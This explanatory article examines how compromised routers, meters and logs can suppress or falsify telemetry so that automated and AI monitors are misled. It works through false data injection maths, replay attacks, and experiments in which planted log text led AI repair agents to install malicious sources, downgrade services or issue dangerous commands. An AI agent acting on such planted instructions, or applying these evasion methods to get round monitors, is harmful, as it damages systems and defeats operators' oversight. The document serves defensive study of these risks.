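# Compromised sensors and network equipment as a threat to automated monitoring

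## How monitoring depends on its sensors

An automated monitor reads measurements from other equipment and raises alarms, or takes action, without a person checking each reading. Monitors include simple statistical tests and, now, AI agents. Telephone companies, cloud providers and power grid operators use them, and several proposals for policing international agreements on AI would put them in data centres. The measurements are called telemetry, and the devices and software that produce them, such as routers, cameras, electricity meters and the small programs that write logs, are called the sensing layer.

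A monitor's only input is what the sensing layer reports, which becomes a problem when an adversary controls part of that layer. An adversary-controlled sensor is one whose reports an opponent can read, suppress or falsify. A monitor fed by such a sensor can run exactly as designed and still miss an intrusion or raise an alarm over a healthy machine. The best-known example of this concern is the long dispute over the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, although that dispute has mostly been about spying, which is a somewhat different problem.

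### From a packet to an alarm

Network equipment is the clearest example because a router both forwards traffic and reports on the traffic it forwards. *Network Telemetry Framework* (Song, Qin and colleagues, 2022), from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, counts as telemetry any information an operator can extract from a network to see its state or decide what to do. This includes traffic statistics, event logs, and snapshots of a device's condition and its configuration.

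Suppose a company's database server sends 3 gigabytes through a router to an address it has never contacted before, in two million packets of 1,500 bytes each. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a standard way to report this traffic. The router observes packets at an observation point, such as one of its ports. Software on the router, called the metering process, captures packet headers there, timestamps them, may keep only a sample, and sorts them into flows. A flow is a set of packets that pass during some interval and share chosen properties, traditionally the source and destination addresses, the source and destination port numbers, and the transport protocol. The metering process keeps a record of each flow with running totals, so the two million packets are reduced to one record that lists the server, the destination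 address, and totals of 2,000,000 packets and 3,000,000,000 bytes.

An exporting process on the same router then sends the record to a collector, a separate machine that gathers records from many routers and stores them in a log. The router also sends other readings, such as a packet count every second. Song and colleagues divide a telemetry system into five components, four of which are normally on the device: the data source, the processing of raw data, the encoding and export, and the handling of requests for data. The fifth, storage and analysis, is usually on the receiving side. So most of the work of producing a reading happens in the device's chips and firmware (built-in software written by the maker), which the operator can seldom inspect.

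Suppose the detection model then compares each night's outgoing traffic from the server with that of the previous thirty nights, and raises an alarm when the figure is more than four standard deviations above the mean. If the mean is 200 megabytes and the standard deviation is 50, the extra 3,000 megabytes put this night (3,200 − 200) / 50 = 60 standard deviations above the mean, so the model raises an alarm.

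The response might be an email to an engineer or software that cuts the server off at once. Song and colleagues note that telemetry is usually meant for machines to read, and describe a final stage of development in which software requests the data, analyses them and changes the network without an operator. In 2022 they thought individual applications of that kind were possible. AI agents have since taken up some of this work. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed such agents and found fairly strong evidence for those that only read and diagnose. The evidence is weaker for agents with more authority to change the network themselves.

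The flow-reporting standard protects data against forgery only between the exporting process and the collector. It requires encryption and certificates that each end checks, which stop an outsider from inserting false records into the stream. These measures give no assurance about anything earlier. A certificate can establish which router sent a record, but a router altered to miscount still has a valid certificate. Sequence numbers have the same limit. The collector must track them to detect lost or inserted messages, but the exporter assigns them, so a record that the metering process never created leaves no gap.

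Network equipment often also has a reporting function for the authorities, separate from the operator's own monitoring. Many countries require service providers to support lawful intercept, the legally authorised interception of communications. *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004) describes how the US manufacturer Cisco supports it through a small set of common interfaces. Copying a chosen customer's traffic to somebody else is therefore an ordinary product feature, and an intruder who gains control of it may not need to install a hidden one.

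### Reading, suppressing and fabricating

In the database server example, an opponent who controls the router but can only read traffic learns which address the server contacted, how much data it sent and, if the data was unencrypted, what it contained. The telemetry remains accurate and the alarm still sounds.

An opponent who can suppress records lets the 3 gigabytes through and deletes the flow record. The night's recorded total stays at 200 megabytes, zero standard deviations from the mean, and triggers no alert. Delaying the record until the theft is over works nearly as well.

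An opponent who can fabricate data keeps the record but changes 3,000 megabytes to 10. The model now computes (210 − 200) / 50 = 0.2. A careful opponent also alters the router's other counters to match, so the readings are consistent with each other but describe a false state. Engineers call this false data injection. An opponent can also use it to invent a record of a huge transfer, which can make an automatic response disconnect a server that made no such transfer.

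Claise and colleagues anticipated all three when they warned that a sophisticated attacker might want to "confuse, disable, or take information from" a collection system. They also describe ways to blind the system without controlling the sensor. When a router exports its records over TCP, the internet's usual method of reliable delivery, an attacker can generate so much traffic for it to measure that the export slows and eventually stalls.

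An attacker can also falsify the stored log, from which the detection model learns what is normal. Suppose the attacker rewrites three of the thirty previous nights to show 3,000 megabytes each. The mean rises to 480 and the standard deviation to roughly 840. A real night of 3,200 megabytes is now only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is under the threshold, even though every reading from the router was accurate. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) reports a small test in which 20 false high-severity attacks were added to the history file that an AI network monitor used to tune its own settings. The monitor then captured much larger traffic files, took longer to process them, and became less efficient at detection. The test covered only one agent in one set-up, but it shows why an attacker might want to edit the stored log. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial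 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an attacker who can drop, delay, replay or inject live telemetry and can also corrupt a fraction of the historical logs.

Bilal and colleagues write that in network operations, integrity failures often matter more than confidentiality failures. This is a judgement in a survey and nobody has measured it, but the reasoning is hard to fault. An attacker who suppresses or fabricates readings determines the monitor's conclusions and, where the response is automatic, what the system does next, while an eavesdropper leaves those conclusions intact. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a coding agent picks software libraries according to telemetry about which ones ran successfully. Without touching the agent itself, an attacker reports failures for the secure libraries and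 successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious library to other users.

Reading is still useful to someone attacking a monitor. Song and colleagues point out that telemetry can reveal exactly which software and patches a device has. An intruder with access to the monitor's data can also work out what to hide. End-to-end encryption is a decent partial defence against reading, since it leaves only addresses, volumes and timing visible to the router. It offers no comparable protection against the other two powers, because the compromised device is the one that writes the record.

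### Honest sensors, hostile input

An accurate sensor can still deliver an attack. In cloud storage, whoever writes or requests a file chooses the name in the request, and the provider's log copies that name word for word, so the entry is a true record of the request. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses a name that reads as an instruction to the AI system investigating the break-in. The AI might adopt the attacker's version of events in its report, or use its tools on things outside the investigation.

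An order hidden in a file name is like a sticker that makes an image classifier misread a road sign. In both cases the sensor works and the model misreads its output, so the remedies are on the model's side. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes separating the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies, limiting and escaping the client's text, and labelling it for the model as data. These measures assume that the provider's fields are accurate. When an adversary controls the sensor, the time, the address and the byte count may be false as well, which leaves no field that the model can rely on. A better model might learn to ignore the hidden order, but no model can work out from a reading of 210 megabytes that the true figure was 3,200 unless other data contradicts the reading.

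### Huawei, ZTE and the argument about spying

Government disputes over these risks have mainly concerned two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE. Ren Zhengfei, a former Chinese military officer, founded Huawei in the late 1980s, and a group of state-owned enterprises linked to China's aerospace ministry founded ZTE in 1985, according to a 2012 account from the legal publisher JD Supra. Critics say that the Chinese state can compel such companies to help its intelligence services, and that their equipment may contain backdoors, hidden means of access that would make it easy to help. Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), in *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues*, wrote for the House Intelligence Committee that China had the means, opportunity and motive to use telecommunications companies for malicious purposes. Critics have since cited a 2017 Chinese law that obliges organisations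 and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. Both companies strongly denied helping Beijing to spy (The Washington Times, 2012), and they and Chinese officials rejected the committee's report, according to Burt (2012) in *Huawei, ZTE, China Strike Back at US Spying Claims*. The dispute continues. In September 2026, European telecoms executives were resisting a planned crackdown, according to the headline of Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). In November, China's commerce ministry accused some EU countries of politicising technology, according to Xinhua's *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment* (2026).

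People on both sides tend to combine separate claims. In one sentence, the Washington Times account of the House report alleges that the equipment secretly sends data to China and that it has flaws that let hackers in. The first claim is about deliberate compromise and the second is about bad workmanship, while the phrase "means, opportunity and motive" asserts only that a compromise is possible. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Many badly made routers have no backdoor, and a backdoor in a well-made router could go undetected.

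The coverage focused on eavesdropping, as the title of PBS NewsHour's *House Report Flags Chinese Telecom Firms on Espionage Fears* (2012) typifies. The House report also stressed the country's reliance on interdependent critical infrastructure, so it was not only about eavesdropping. But a router that copies a minister's calls is much easier to explain to the public than one that leaves a line out of a log. It is also easier to look for, because stolen data has to be sent somewhere and an inspector can watch for the traffic, whereas suppressing a record creates no traffic. Even a thorough search that finds no covert transmissions therefore gives little evidence about whether equipment has the capabilities that would most harm an automated monitor, such as suppressing records.

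### Three routes to control, and what a ban reaches

An opponent can gain these powers through the maker, by tampering with the device in transit, or by breaking in later.

The maker can compromise a device most easily, since it designs the device, writes its firmware and usually supplies the updates. Its suppliers share some of that access. *SpyChain* (2025) describes a simulation of a small satellite with malicious software already aboard as one of its components. The satellite's flight software trusted every component to publish messages on its internal network, so the malicious one could issue false diagnostics, including an invented drop in propellant pressure with advice to switch off the thrusters. These messages blended in with real telemetry at the ground station. The simulation shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it happens. Compromise by the maker is hard to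 prevent because a firmware update can change a device that was clean when delivered.

Tampering in transit means intercepting a device between the factory and the customer and altering its hardware or software. The maker may not know about it, so buying a trusted brand is no protection. A trusted brand might even be a better target because of who buys it.

After installation, an intruder can break in through a flaw in the equipment or with a stolen password. This risk depends heavily on the quality of the engineering and much less on the maker's nationality. The intruder can gain the same three powers that a dishonest maker would have had, including access to lawful-intercept functions.

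A ban on a vendor directly affects only the first route. It removes that company's firmware, its updates and any access its maintenance staff had, though the replacement may still contain chips or code from suppliers in the same country. It does not stop anyone from tampering with the replacement in transit. It could make later break-ins more or less likely, because a ban based on a government's influence over the vendor does not determine whether the new equipment will be better or worse made and maintained than the old. A ban also leaves operators with fewer makers to choose from, so they are more likely to fill their networks with devices from one supplier. This raises the risk of shared-supplier failure, in which a single flaw or bad update corrupts many sensors at once.

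## Theory: what can be inferred when some sensors lie

A monitor can detect a false reading only by comparing it with something else, such as another sensor, an earlier reading or a law of physics. Power engineers have relied on such comparisons since at least 1970, because meters break and operators need to know which readings to ignore. The method works well for broken meters, but three computer scientists showed in 2009 that an attacker who understands it can evade it entirely. They published the full account in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011).

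### Estimating a state from many meters

A control centre wants to know the state of its grid, which in practice usually means an electrical quantity called the voltage angle at each connection point. It works these out from meters spread across the grid. Write the n unknown quantities as a list x, and the m meter readings as a list z. In the simplified, linear model that Liu and colleagues use,

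z = Hx + e

where H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, giving the effect of each unknown on each meter, and e stands for the meters' small random errors. A grid normally has more meters than unknowns, so no x fits every reading exactly. The software picks the estimate x̂ that makes the sum of the squared misfits as small as possible. For equally accurate meters the formula is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

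where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. (If some meters are more accurate than others, the formula gains weights, which make no difference to the argument below.) The misfit that remains, z − Hx̂, is called the residual. The software measures its overall size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold, which engineers set according to how many false alarms they will put up with.

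A broken meter disagrees with the meters around it, so it produces a large residual. Every detection method that Liu and colleagues reviewed depended on this, including the ones that engineers had designed for several bad readings at once. The attack avoids it by adding a carefully chosen list of false amounts, a, to the readings. The attacker first picks the error c that the control centre should make, and then sets a = Hc. The new estimate is

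(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀHc = x̂ + c

so the estimate moves by exactly c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the original readings raised no alarm, the false ones raise none either, however large c is.

Replacing the least-squares formula with a better algorithm or an AI model would not solve the problem. The altered readings z + Hc equal H(x + c) + e, which is what accurate meters would have sent if the true state had been x + c. Because the two situations produce the same data, no analysis of that data alone can tell them apart.

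Knowing which states are likely before seeing the readings can help detect an attack. Liu and colleagues report that one response to their 2009 paper was a detector that uses this knowledge. It makes a sudden, large c risky for the attacker, but a patient attacker can increase c gradually. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) describes how a gradual attack could work in a commercial greenhouse, where the anomaly detector regularly retrains on recent data because growing plants change what is normal. An attacker could feed it slightly odd readings for weeks until it accepts plainly abnormal conditions.

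### What the attacker needs

An attacker who can alter only some of the meters has to find an a = Hc that is zero for every other meter. Liu and colleagues proved that one always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, and it often exists with far fewer. They tested the attack on a standard simulated grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. With roughly 300 unknowns, the theorem guarantees an attack only if the attacker controls more than 800 meters, but in most cases 10 were enough to put a chosen false value into one chosen unknown. This is because each unknown in a real grid affects only a few meters, so H is mostly zeros and only those few meters have to change. When the attacker could alter just four meters and any undetected error would do, an ordinary PC found a suitable attack in about a tenth of a second.

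Liu and colleagues acknowledged practical obstacles to the attack. The attacker must know H, which depends on how the grid is connected and changes with maintenance and breakdowns. The attacker must also reach the meters, many of which are inside guarded substations. The linear model is only an approximation for large grids, and experienced control room staff might notice something odd.

These obstacles protect an automated monitor less well. A company that makes the meters, or controls their updates, does not need to break into a substation. Someone who can read the telemetry may be able to learn much of the layout from it. And an automated monitor has no experienced person to notice a problem. Some systems are also much easier to reach than a substation. Vakhnovskyi estimates that a current source costing about $30, wired in beside a greenhouse's carbon dioxide sensor, could make the controller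 read a falsely low concentration and release more gas into a room where people work. The estimate comes from a threat model, and he does not report that anyone has done this.

### Three counters on one flow

The smallest useful example has three counters measuring the same flow of traffic, whose true value is 100. H is a column of three ones, and the estimate is the average of the three readings. If each counter's random error has a standard deviation of 1 and the operator accepts a false alarm 1% of the time, the threshold for the residual is about 3.0. After an alarm, the software discards the reading with the largest residual, recalculates, and repeats until the alarm stops, a rule that engineers were already using in 1970.

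| Falsified counters | Readings | Average | Size of residual | Alarm | Reading discarded | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 1.4 | No | None | 100 |
| One | 100, 101, 40 | 80.3 | 49.4 | Yes | 40 (false) | 100.5 |
| Two | 40, 41, 99 | 60 | 47.8 | Yes | 99 (accurate) | 40.5 |
| Three | 40, 41, 39 | 40 | 1.4 | No | None | 40 |

The method works when only one counter is falsified. The false reading of 40 is about 40 below the average, while the other two are about 20 above it, so the software removes the false reading and recovers nearly the right answer.

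With two false readings, the alarm still sounds, but the accurate counter looks faulty because its reading is 39 away from the average, while the false ones are 20 and 19 away. The software discards the accurate reading and, because 40 and 41 agree closely, accepts their average of 40.5. Power engineers knew about this problem before anyone studied it as an attack. They called such readings interacting bad measurements and developed more elaborate ways to identify them, but those methods still used the size of the residual to decide whether there was a problem.

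When the attacker compromises all three counters and subtracts 60 from each, the attack has the form a = Hc with c = −60. Nothing looks wrong because the residual is 1.4, the same as with the accurate readings.

Small false readings can go undetected even when the attacker controls only one counter. If the third counter reports 97 instead of 99, the estimate falls from 100 to 99.3, but the residual is about 2.9, too small to trigger the alarm. Liu and colleagues call exploiting this tolerance a generalised false data injection attack. In the three-counter case, the attack shifts the estimate by less than one unit, but in their simulations the effects were larger in large grids than in small ones.

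### How many compromised sensors a system can tolerate

The table illustrates two limits for a single quantity measured by several sensors. If an attacker controls at most k of them, k + 1 sensors are enough to detect false readings, since at least one accurate reading will contradict them. To recover the true value, the operator needs 2k + 1 sensors, so that accurate sensors outnumber compromised ones. Both limits assume that the operator is right about k, that all the sensors measure the same quantity, and that the false readings differ from the true value by much more than the random errors do.

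Three counters can therefore detect two compromised counters or correct one, but they cannot guarantee both at once. When two readings agree and the third differs, the monitor cannot tell whether one counter is compromised or two. In the row with two falsified counters, the alarm was correct, but the repair produced a false reading of 40.5. An operator who investigates every disagreement benefits from the alarm, whereas software that silently drops the outlier passes the false reading to whatever acts on it.

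Most systems are more complicated than three copies of one counter. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) found the equivalent limit for any system whose state changes according to known linear equations. A system is observable if someone who watches its sensors for long enough could work out its complete state. An operator can recover the true state despite k compromised sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2k sensors are removed.

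The doubling is needed because otherwise an attacker who controls k sensors could make two different states produce the same data. Suppose that removing some set of 2k sensors makes the system unobservable. Then two different states, P and Q, look identical on all the remaining sensors. The 2k sensors can be split into two equal groups. If the true state is P, an attacker can make the first group report what it would show under Q. If the true state is Q, an attacker can make the second group report what it would show under P. Either way, the operator sees the first group showing Q, the second showing P and every other sensor fitting both. Each explanation requires only k compromised sensors, so the operator has no grounds for preferring one.

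The number of false readings a system can tolerate depends on more than its number of sensors. Consider a junction where two lines of traffic merge. One meter reads the first line (60), another reads the second (40), and a third reads the combined flow (100). An operator can work out both flows after losing any one meter, but not after losing two. By the rule, this system cannot correct a single false reading. If the first meter reports 10, the readings don't add up and trigger an alarm, but the operator can't tell whether the first line is carrying 60, the second is carrying 90, or the total is 50. If the attacker also controls the meter on the combined flow and sets it to 50, the readings add up and there is no alarm, even though the meter on the second line is still accurate. With three meters on a single flow, the operator could correct one falsified reading and detect two.

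Fawzi and colleagues also showed that the number of correctable sensors is always less than half. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) gives the reason: if an attacker controlled half the sensors, the rule would require the system to be observable after all of them were removed, which is impossible. For "almost all" systems, in the mathematical sense of those whose coefficients have no special pattern, the limit is the largest whole number below half the number of sensors. Systems that people build usually do have a pattern, so their limit can be lower. The junction has three meters and would be able to correct one if it had no such pattern, but it cannot, because each line's flow affects only two of the three.

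Readings over time can reveal things that a single snapshot cannot, but for a system with n unknowns, the number of correctable sensors stops rising after n rounds of readings. That number is also hard to compute for a particular system. The straightforward method checks every possible subset of sensors, about a trillion for 40 sensors, and Fawzi and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a much faster method for the general case.

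The theorem holds whatever values the attacker reports, and whether the attacker has altered a sensor or the link that carries its readings. But it assumes that the operator knows the system's equations exactly, that the set of compromised sensors stays the same, and that the accurate sensors have no random error. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) dropped the last assumption and could no longer guarantee an exact answer. Fawzi and colleagues justified the fixed set by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation. That is reasonable for an intruder who breaks into devices one at a time, but a malicious update could add a thousand devices to the set overnight.

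### Replayed readings and secret test signals

An attacker who does not know the system's equations can still send the monitor convincing readings through a replay attack, which involves recording the sensors during normal operation and playing the recording back while doing something harmful. In a talk announcement (CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*), Bruno Sinopoli, who studied the problem with Yilin Mo, compared this to intruders looping security camera footage. The Stuxnet malware used a version of the attack to hide damage to Iranian centrifuges.

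A recording passes the residual test because its readings were once true, so they fit each other and the equations. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, describes conditions under which a detector that only watches is useless against replay, because its chance of raising an alarm during the attack falls to its ordinary false-alarm rate. Many ordinary controllers meet these conditions.

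Mo and Sinopoli proposed an active test, in which the controller adds a small random signal to its own commands, keeps the values secret, and checks whether the sensor readings respond to them. Weerakkody and colleagues compare this secret signal, or watermark, to the random number that one computer sends another to check that the reply is not a copy of an old one.

Suppose a network operator sends secret test traffic through a router whose normal load is a steady 100 units a minute, and the test amounts in three successive minutes are 7, 2 and 9. A working counter reports 107, 102 and 109. A counter that replays last week's figures reports totals that include last week's test traffic, perhaps 104, 108 and 101, and the operator can detect the replay from the mismatch.

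In a real system the normal load varies too, so the controller looks for a statistical relationship. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) sets out a compact version. Suppose each new reading equals A times the last reading, plus B times the command, plus a random disturbance. If the command is u and the secret signal is s, the controller calculates

r = (new reading) − A × (last reading) − B × (u + s)

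When the readings are live, the subtraction removes the effect of s, and r is just the disturbance. When they come from a recording, they contain the effect of an old signal instead, so subtracting Bs makes r correlated with s. The strength of this correlation depends on B times the variance of the secret signal, so a stronger signal makes the attack easier to detect.

A stronger signal also disturbs the process more. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) treat this as a tradeoff between control performance and the chance of detection. When Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a replay attack on four connected water tanks, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the signal they used raised the value of the controller's cost function by 30%.

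Researchers are still extending the idea. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) designs signals for systems that do not follow linear equations. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues apply the idea to a simulated robot arm that steers by camera near a moving human arm. Nobody can write equations for how the camera image should change when the robot arm moves slightly, so they trained a neural network to predict it. A second learned component adjusts the strength of the secret signal according to how suspicious the readings look. If they continue to look suspicious, the robot comes to a smooth stop.

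Weerakkody and colleagues point out that the method catches old data but does not catch an attacker who shifts live data. If the compromised counter in the example subtracts 60 from each true count, it reports 47, 42 and 49. The test traffic still shows up perfectly, but every reading is 60 too low. This is a serious weakness for equipment that a hostile maker has built or altered, because the real traffic passes through a compromised router, which can falsify live counts without needing a recording. Secret signals are a better defence against an attacker who controls the link between the sensor and the monitor but cannot see the live values.

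Weerakkody and colleagues propose a remedy they call a moving target. The operator attaches extra components to the system, puts sensors on them, and changes their behavior on a secret schedule. An attacker who shifts the main readings must also shift the extra ones to match, which is impossible without the schedule. In their simulation, an attacker who knew the schedule could change the water levels substantially without detection, while one who knew only its general statistics was easy to catch. The extra hardware is costly, and the remedy fails if the schedule leaks.

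### Independent checks and shared suppliers

Extra sensors are useful only if the attacker would have to compromise them separately. Suppose that each of three counters has a 1% chance of being compromised, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least two are compromised, which gives the false readings a majority, is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that all three have the same maker, and that the 1% is the chance that someone has compromised the maker's update system. Either all three counters are sound or all three are false, and the probability of a false majority is 1%, about 34 times higher. The probability that all three are false, so that not even an alarm sounds, goes from one in a million to one in a hundred.

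Buying more counters of the same make doesn't reduce the risk from a compromise that affects them all. If each counter had a 1% chance of being compromised, five independent counters would have a false majority about 0.001% of the time. If the five shared an update system with the same 1% chance of compromise, the figure would be about 1%. Even a small shared risk can outweigh the independent ones. Three otherwise independent counters with a 0.1% chance of compromise through a common chip would have a false majority about 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.03% without the shared risk.

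Using a second maker helps the operator detect false readings, but correcting them reliably requires a third. Suppose two counters come from one maker and the third from another, and each maker has an independent 1% chance of compromise. A false majority is still 1% likely, because the first maker supplies two of the three counters. But the chance that all three are false drops to 0.01%, and if only one maker is compromised, the disagreement between counters can alert the operator. The k in the limits above should therefore count the separate points of compromise as well as the devices.

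The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Assuming independence is also optimistic. Meters break at random, but an attacker who needs two votes out of three will pick the two easiest targets and may keep trying until both are compromised. The arithmetic also assumes that compromised counters report matching false values, which overstates the risk from unrelated intruders, who would seldom agree on 40, 41 and 39. A single intruder who controls all three can easily make them agree, which is another reason to worry more about a shared supplier than about several unrelated break-ins.

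A check that uses a different physical effect can be stronger than another copy of the same instrument. Vakhnovskyi suggests using the plants in a greenhouse to check the climate sensors. A camera tracks the plants' height, leaf area and colour, and if the sensors report ideal conditions while the crop grows badly, the readings may be false. An attacker who has corrupted the sensors through one vendor or one update channel would also have to fake the growth of the plants. He has not tested the idea. Crops respond slowly and can fail for other reasons, and a camera that sends its images through the same compromised controller adds little. For an actual incident, he advises sending people in with handheld thermometers and gas monitors, which is probably more reliable.

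The same reasoning applies to a network. An operator could compare a router's byte count with the records of the sending server, the next router, or the recipient. To go undetected, the false report of 10 megabytes for a 3,000-megabyte transfer would then have to match records on several machines. How much this comparison helps depends on who made those machines and who can update them.

### The trustworthy channel that defences assume

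Recent work on AI defence tends to assume that some part of the sensing layer survives, and the better papers state this assumption. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* requires that "at least one trustworthy telemetry path remains observable", caps the proportion of channels that the attacker controls, and excludes an attacker who takes over the whole network or the defence software. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that their robot has a trustworthy sensor for its own motion, which the emergency stop relies on.

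A designer has to make an assumption of this kind, since no defence is mathematically possible against an attacker who controls everything. But one trustworthy channel is not enough by itself. If three counters read 40, 41 and 99 and only the third is trustworthy, the usual procedure discards its reading. The monitor also needs to know which channel to trust, or needs most of the channels to be trustworthy. Parameshwaran and colleagues name the trusted sensor in advance, which works if they choose the right one. Neither condition is safe to assume in a network full of routers that share one maker and one update system.

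Agreement between sensors can be badly misleading when they share a single point of compromise. If three counters report nearly the same value and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all three are false is about one in a million if they are independent, but remains 1% if one compromise would affect them all. In the second case, a monitor that treats the readings as independent will underestimate the chance that they are all false by a factor of about ten thousand.

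## Experiments and field data: AI monitors given false telemetry

The theory covers what an attacker could do to an idealised monitor, but experiments are needed to measure how often real AI monitors accept false telemetry. Most experiments so far have given the attacker less power than a dishonest equipment maker would have, so they are only indirect evidence about that threat.

### AI agents that repair computer systems

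Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of AI agents in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. The agents they tested use large language models to diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. When an alert goes off, such an agent reads logs, performance figures and traces of how requests moved through the system, then proposes or carries out a repair. The attacker was an outside user with no special access or knowledge of the system's internals. Applications often log a failed request together with text the user sent, so an outsider can get text into the telemetry. In this test, the attacker's text gave a plausible but false explanation of the fault and recommended a harmful repair.

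The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three demonstration applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system). The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: add a malicious software source, downgrade a service to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The team ran each of the 36 combinations five times on a freshly reset system, for 180 trials, and counted an attack as successful if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. A separate AI model judged the matches, and the team found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

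The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, with rates of 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system. It succeeded more often against GPT-4o (96%) than GPT-4.1 (84%), and about equally often against the two agent designs, ReAct (91%) and Flash (89%). Downgrading a service was the easiest repair to induce, at 93%, probably because it looks like something an engineer might do.

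Many of the failures had little to do with the agents' judgement. In the hotel system the attacker's text could reach only the traces, which recorded it as part of a web address. The encoding garbled it, and the agents often ignored the result. The shop produced so much telemetry beyond the attacker's reach that agents often never opened a planted entry. In other trials the agent did recognise the attack. (The failure analysis counts 13 failed runs on the hotel system, whereas a success rate of 82% implies 11. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.)

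The team also tried cruder attacks, using ten standard phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions. None of them worked, even in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and the agent identified the text as malicious more than half the time. The false diagnoses were hard to filter out automatically. Two commercial detectors of planted instructions caught none of them, and a third, from academic researchers, caught 15%.

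Requiring a person to approve each repair may help less than hoped. The agents' false diagnoses often included accurate details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer reviewing a proposed repair would therefore see a diagnosis that fitted the system.

### Tests on newer models

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) ran a related test in April 2026 on eight models, including two from Anthropic that are newer than GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025). The models had permission to investigate and fix problems. Shah planted commands in 32 realistic cloud logs and error reports, gave them to each model five times, and intercepted the commands so that nothing ran.

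| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Detected the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 72% |

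Detecting an attack did not always stop a model from doing something dangerous. Sonnet never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19% of trials with planted text and in none when Shah gave it harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have influenced it. Opus issued dangerous commands in 16% of trials with planted text and 18% with harmless logs, so its dangerous commands may have had nothing to do with the attack.

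Telling the agents to investigate but not fix anything cut the rate for planted commands to 30% for Llama and below 2% for the other models. This protects the system from bad repairs by the agents, but a person who acts on a misleading diagnosis can still damage it.

These results suggest that better models can resist planted text, but they don't show that newer models would resist the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, which relied on a tailored explanation of the fault. Research on this has also lagged behind the release of new models. *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a May 2026 study of AI assistants for security teams, still used GPT-4o mini.

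A more basic reason for caution is that neither Shah nor Pasquini and colleagues tested agents on falsified numbers from a compromised device. Pasquini and colleagues note that their planted text usually looked out of place, because there is no good reason for a log to contain advice on how to fix a fault. They think more advanced models are more likely to notice this, but a false number does not stand out in the same way.

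### Why cleaning the logs does not stop a dishonest device

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry. Before deployment, the operator sends a unique marker through the inputs that outsiders can reach and finds every place where it appears in the logs, measurements and traces. The software turns each place into a template that identifies the fields an outsider can fill. This produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel system. In operation, the software replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still detect, for instance, that one user caused forty errors.

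When the team repeated the attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. The defence also seemed to have little effect on the agent's ability to find faults. On 12 standard fault-finding tasks, run three times each, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it, although this was too few runs to detect a small drop in performance.

This defence, like the separation of log fields described earlier, accepts whatever the system itself writes. It masks the username in a failed login record but keeps the time and the error code, both of which a compromised device can falsify. A router's flow record contains no text from outsiders to mask, so a false total reaches the agent unchanged. Masking the totals too would leave the agent with nothing to diagnose. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that their defence cannot stop an attacker who compromises the supply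 chain.

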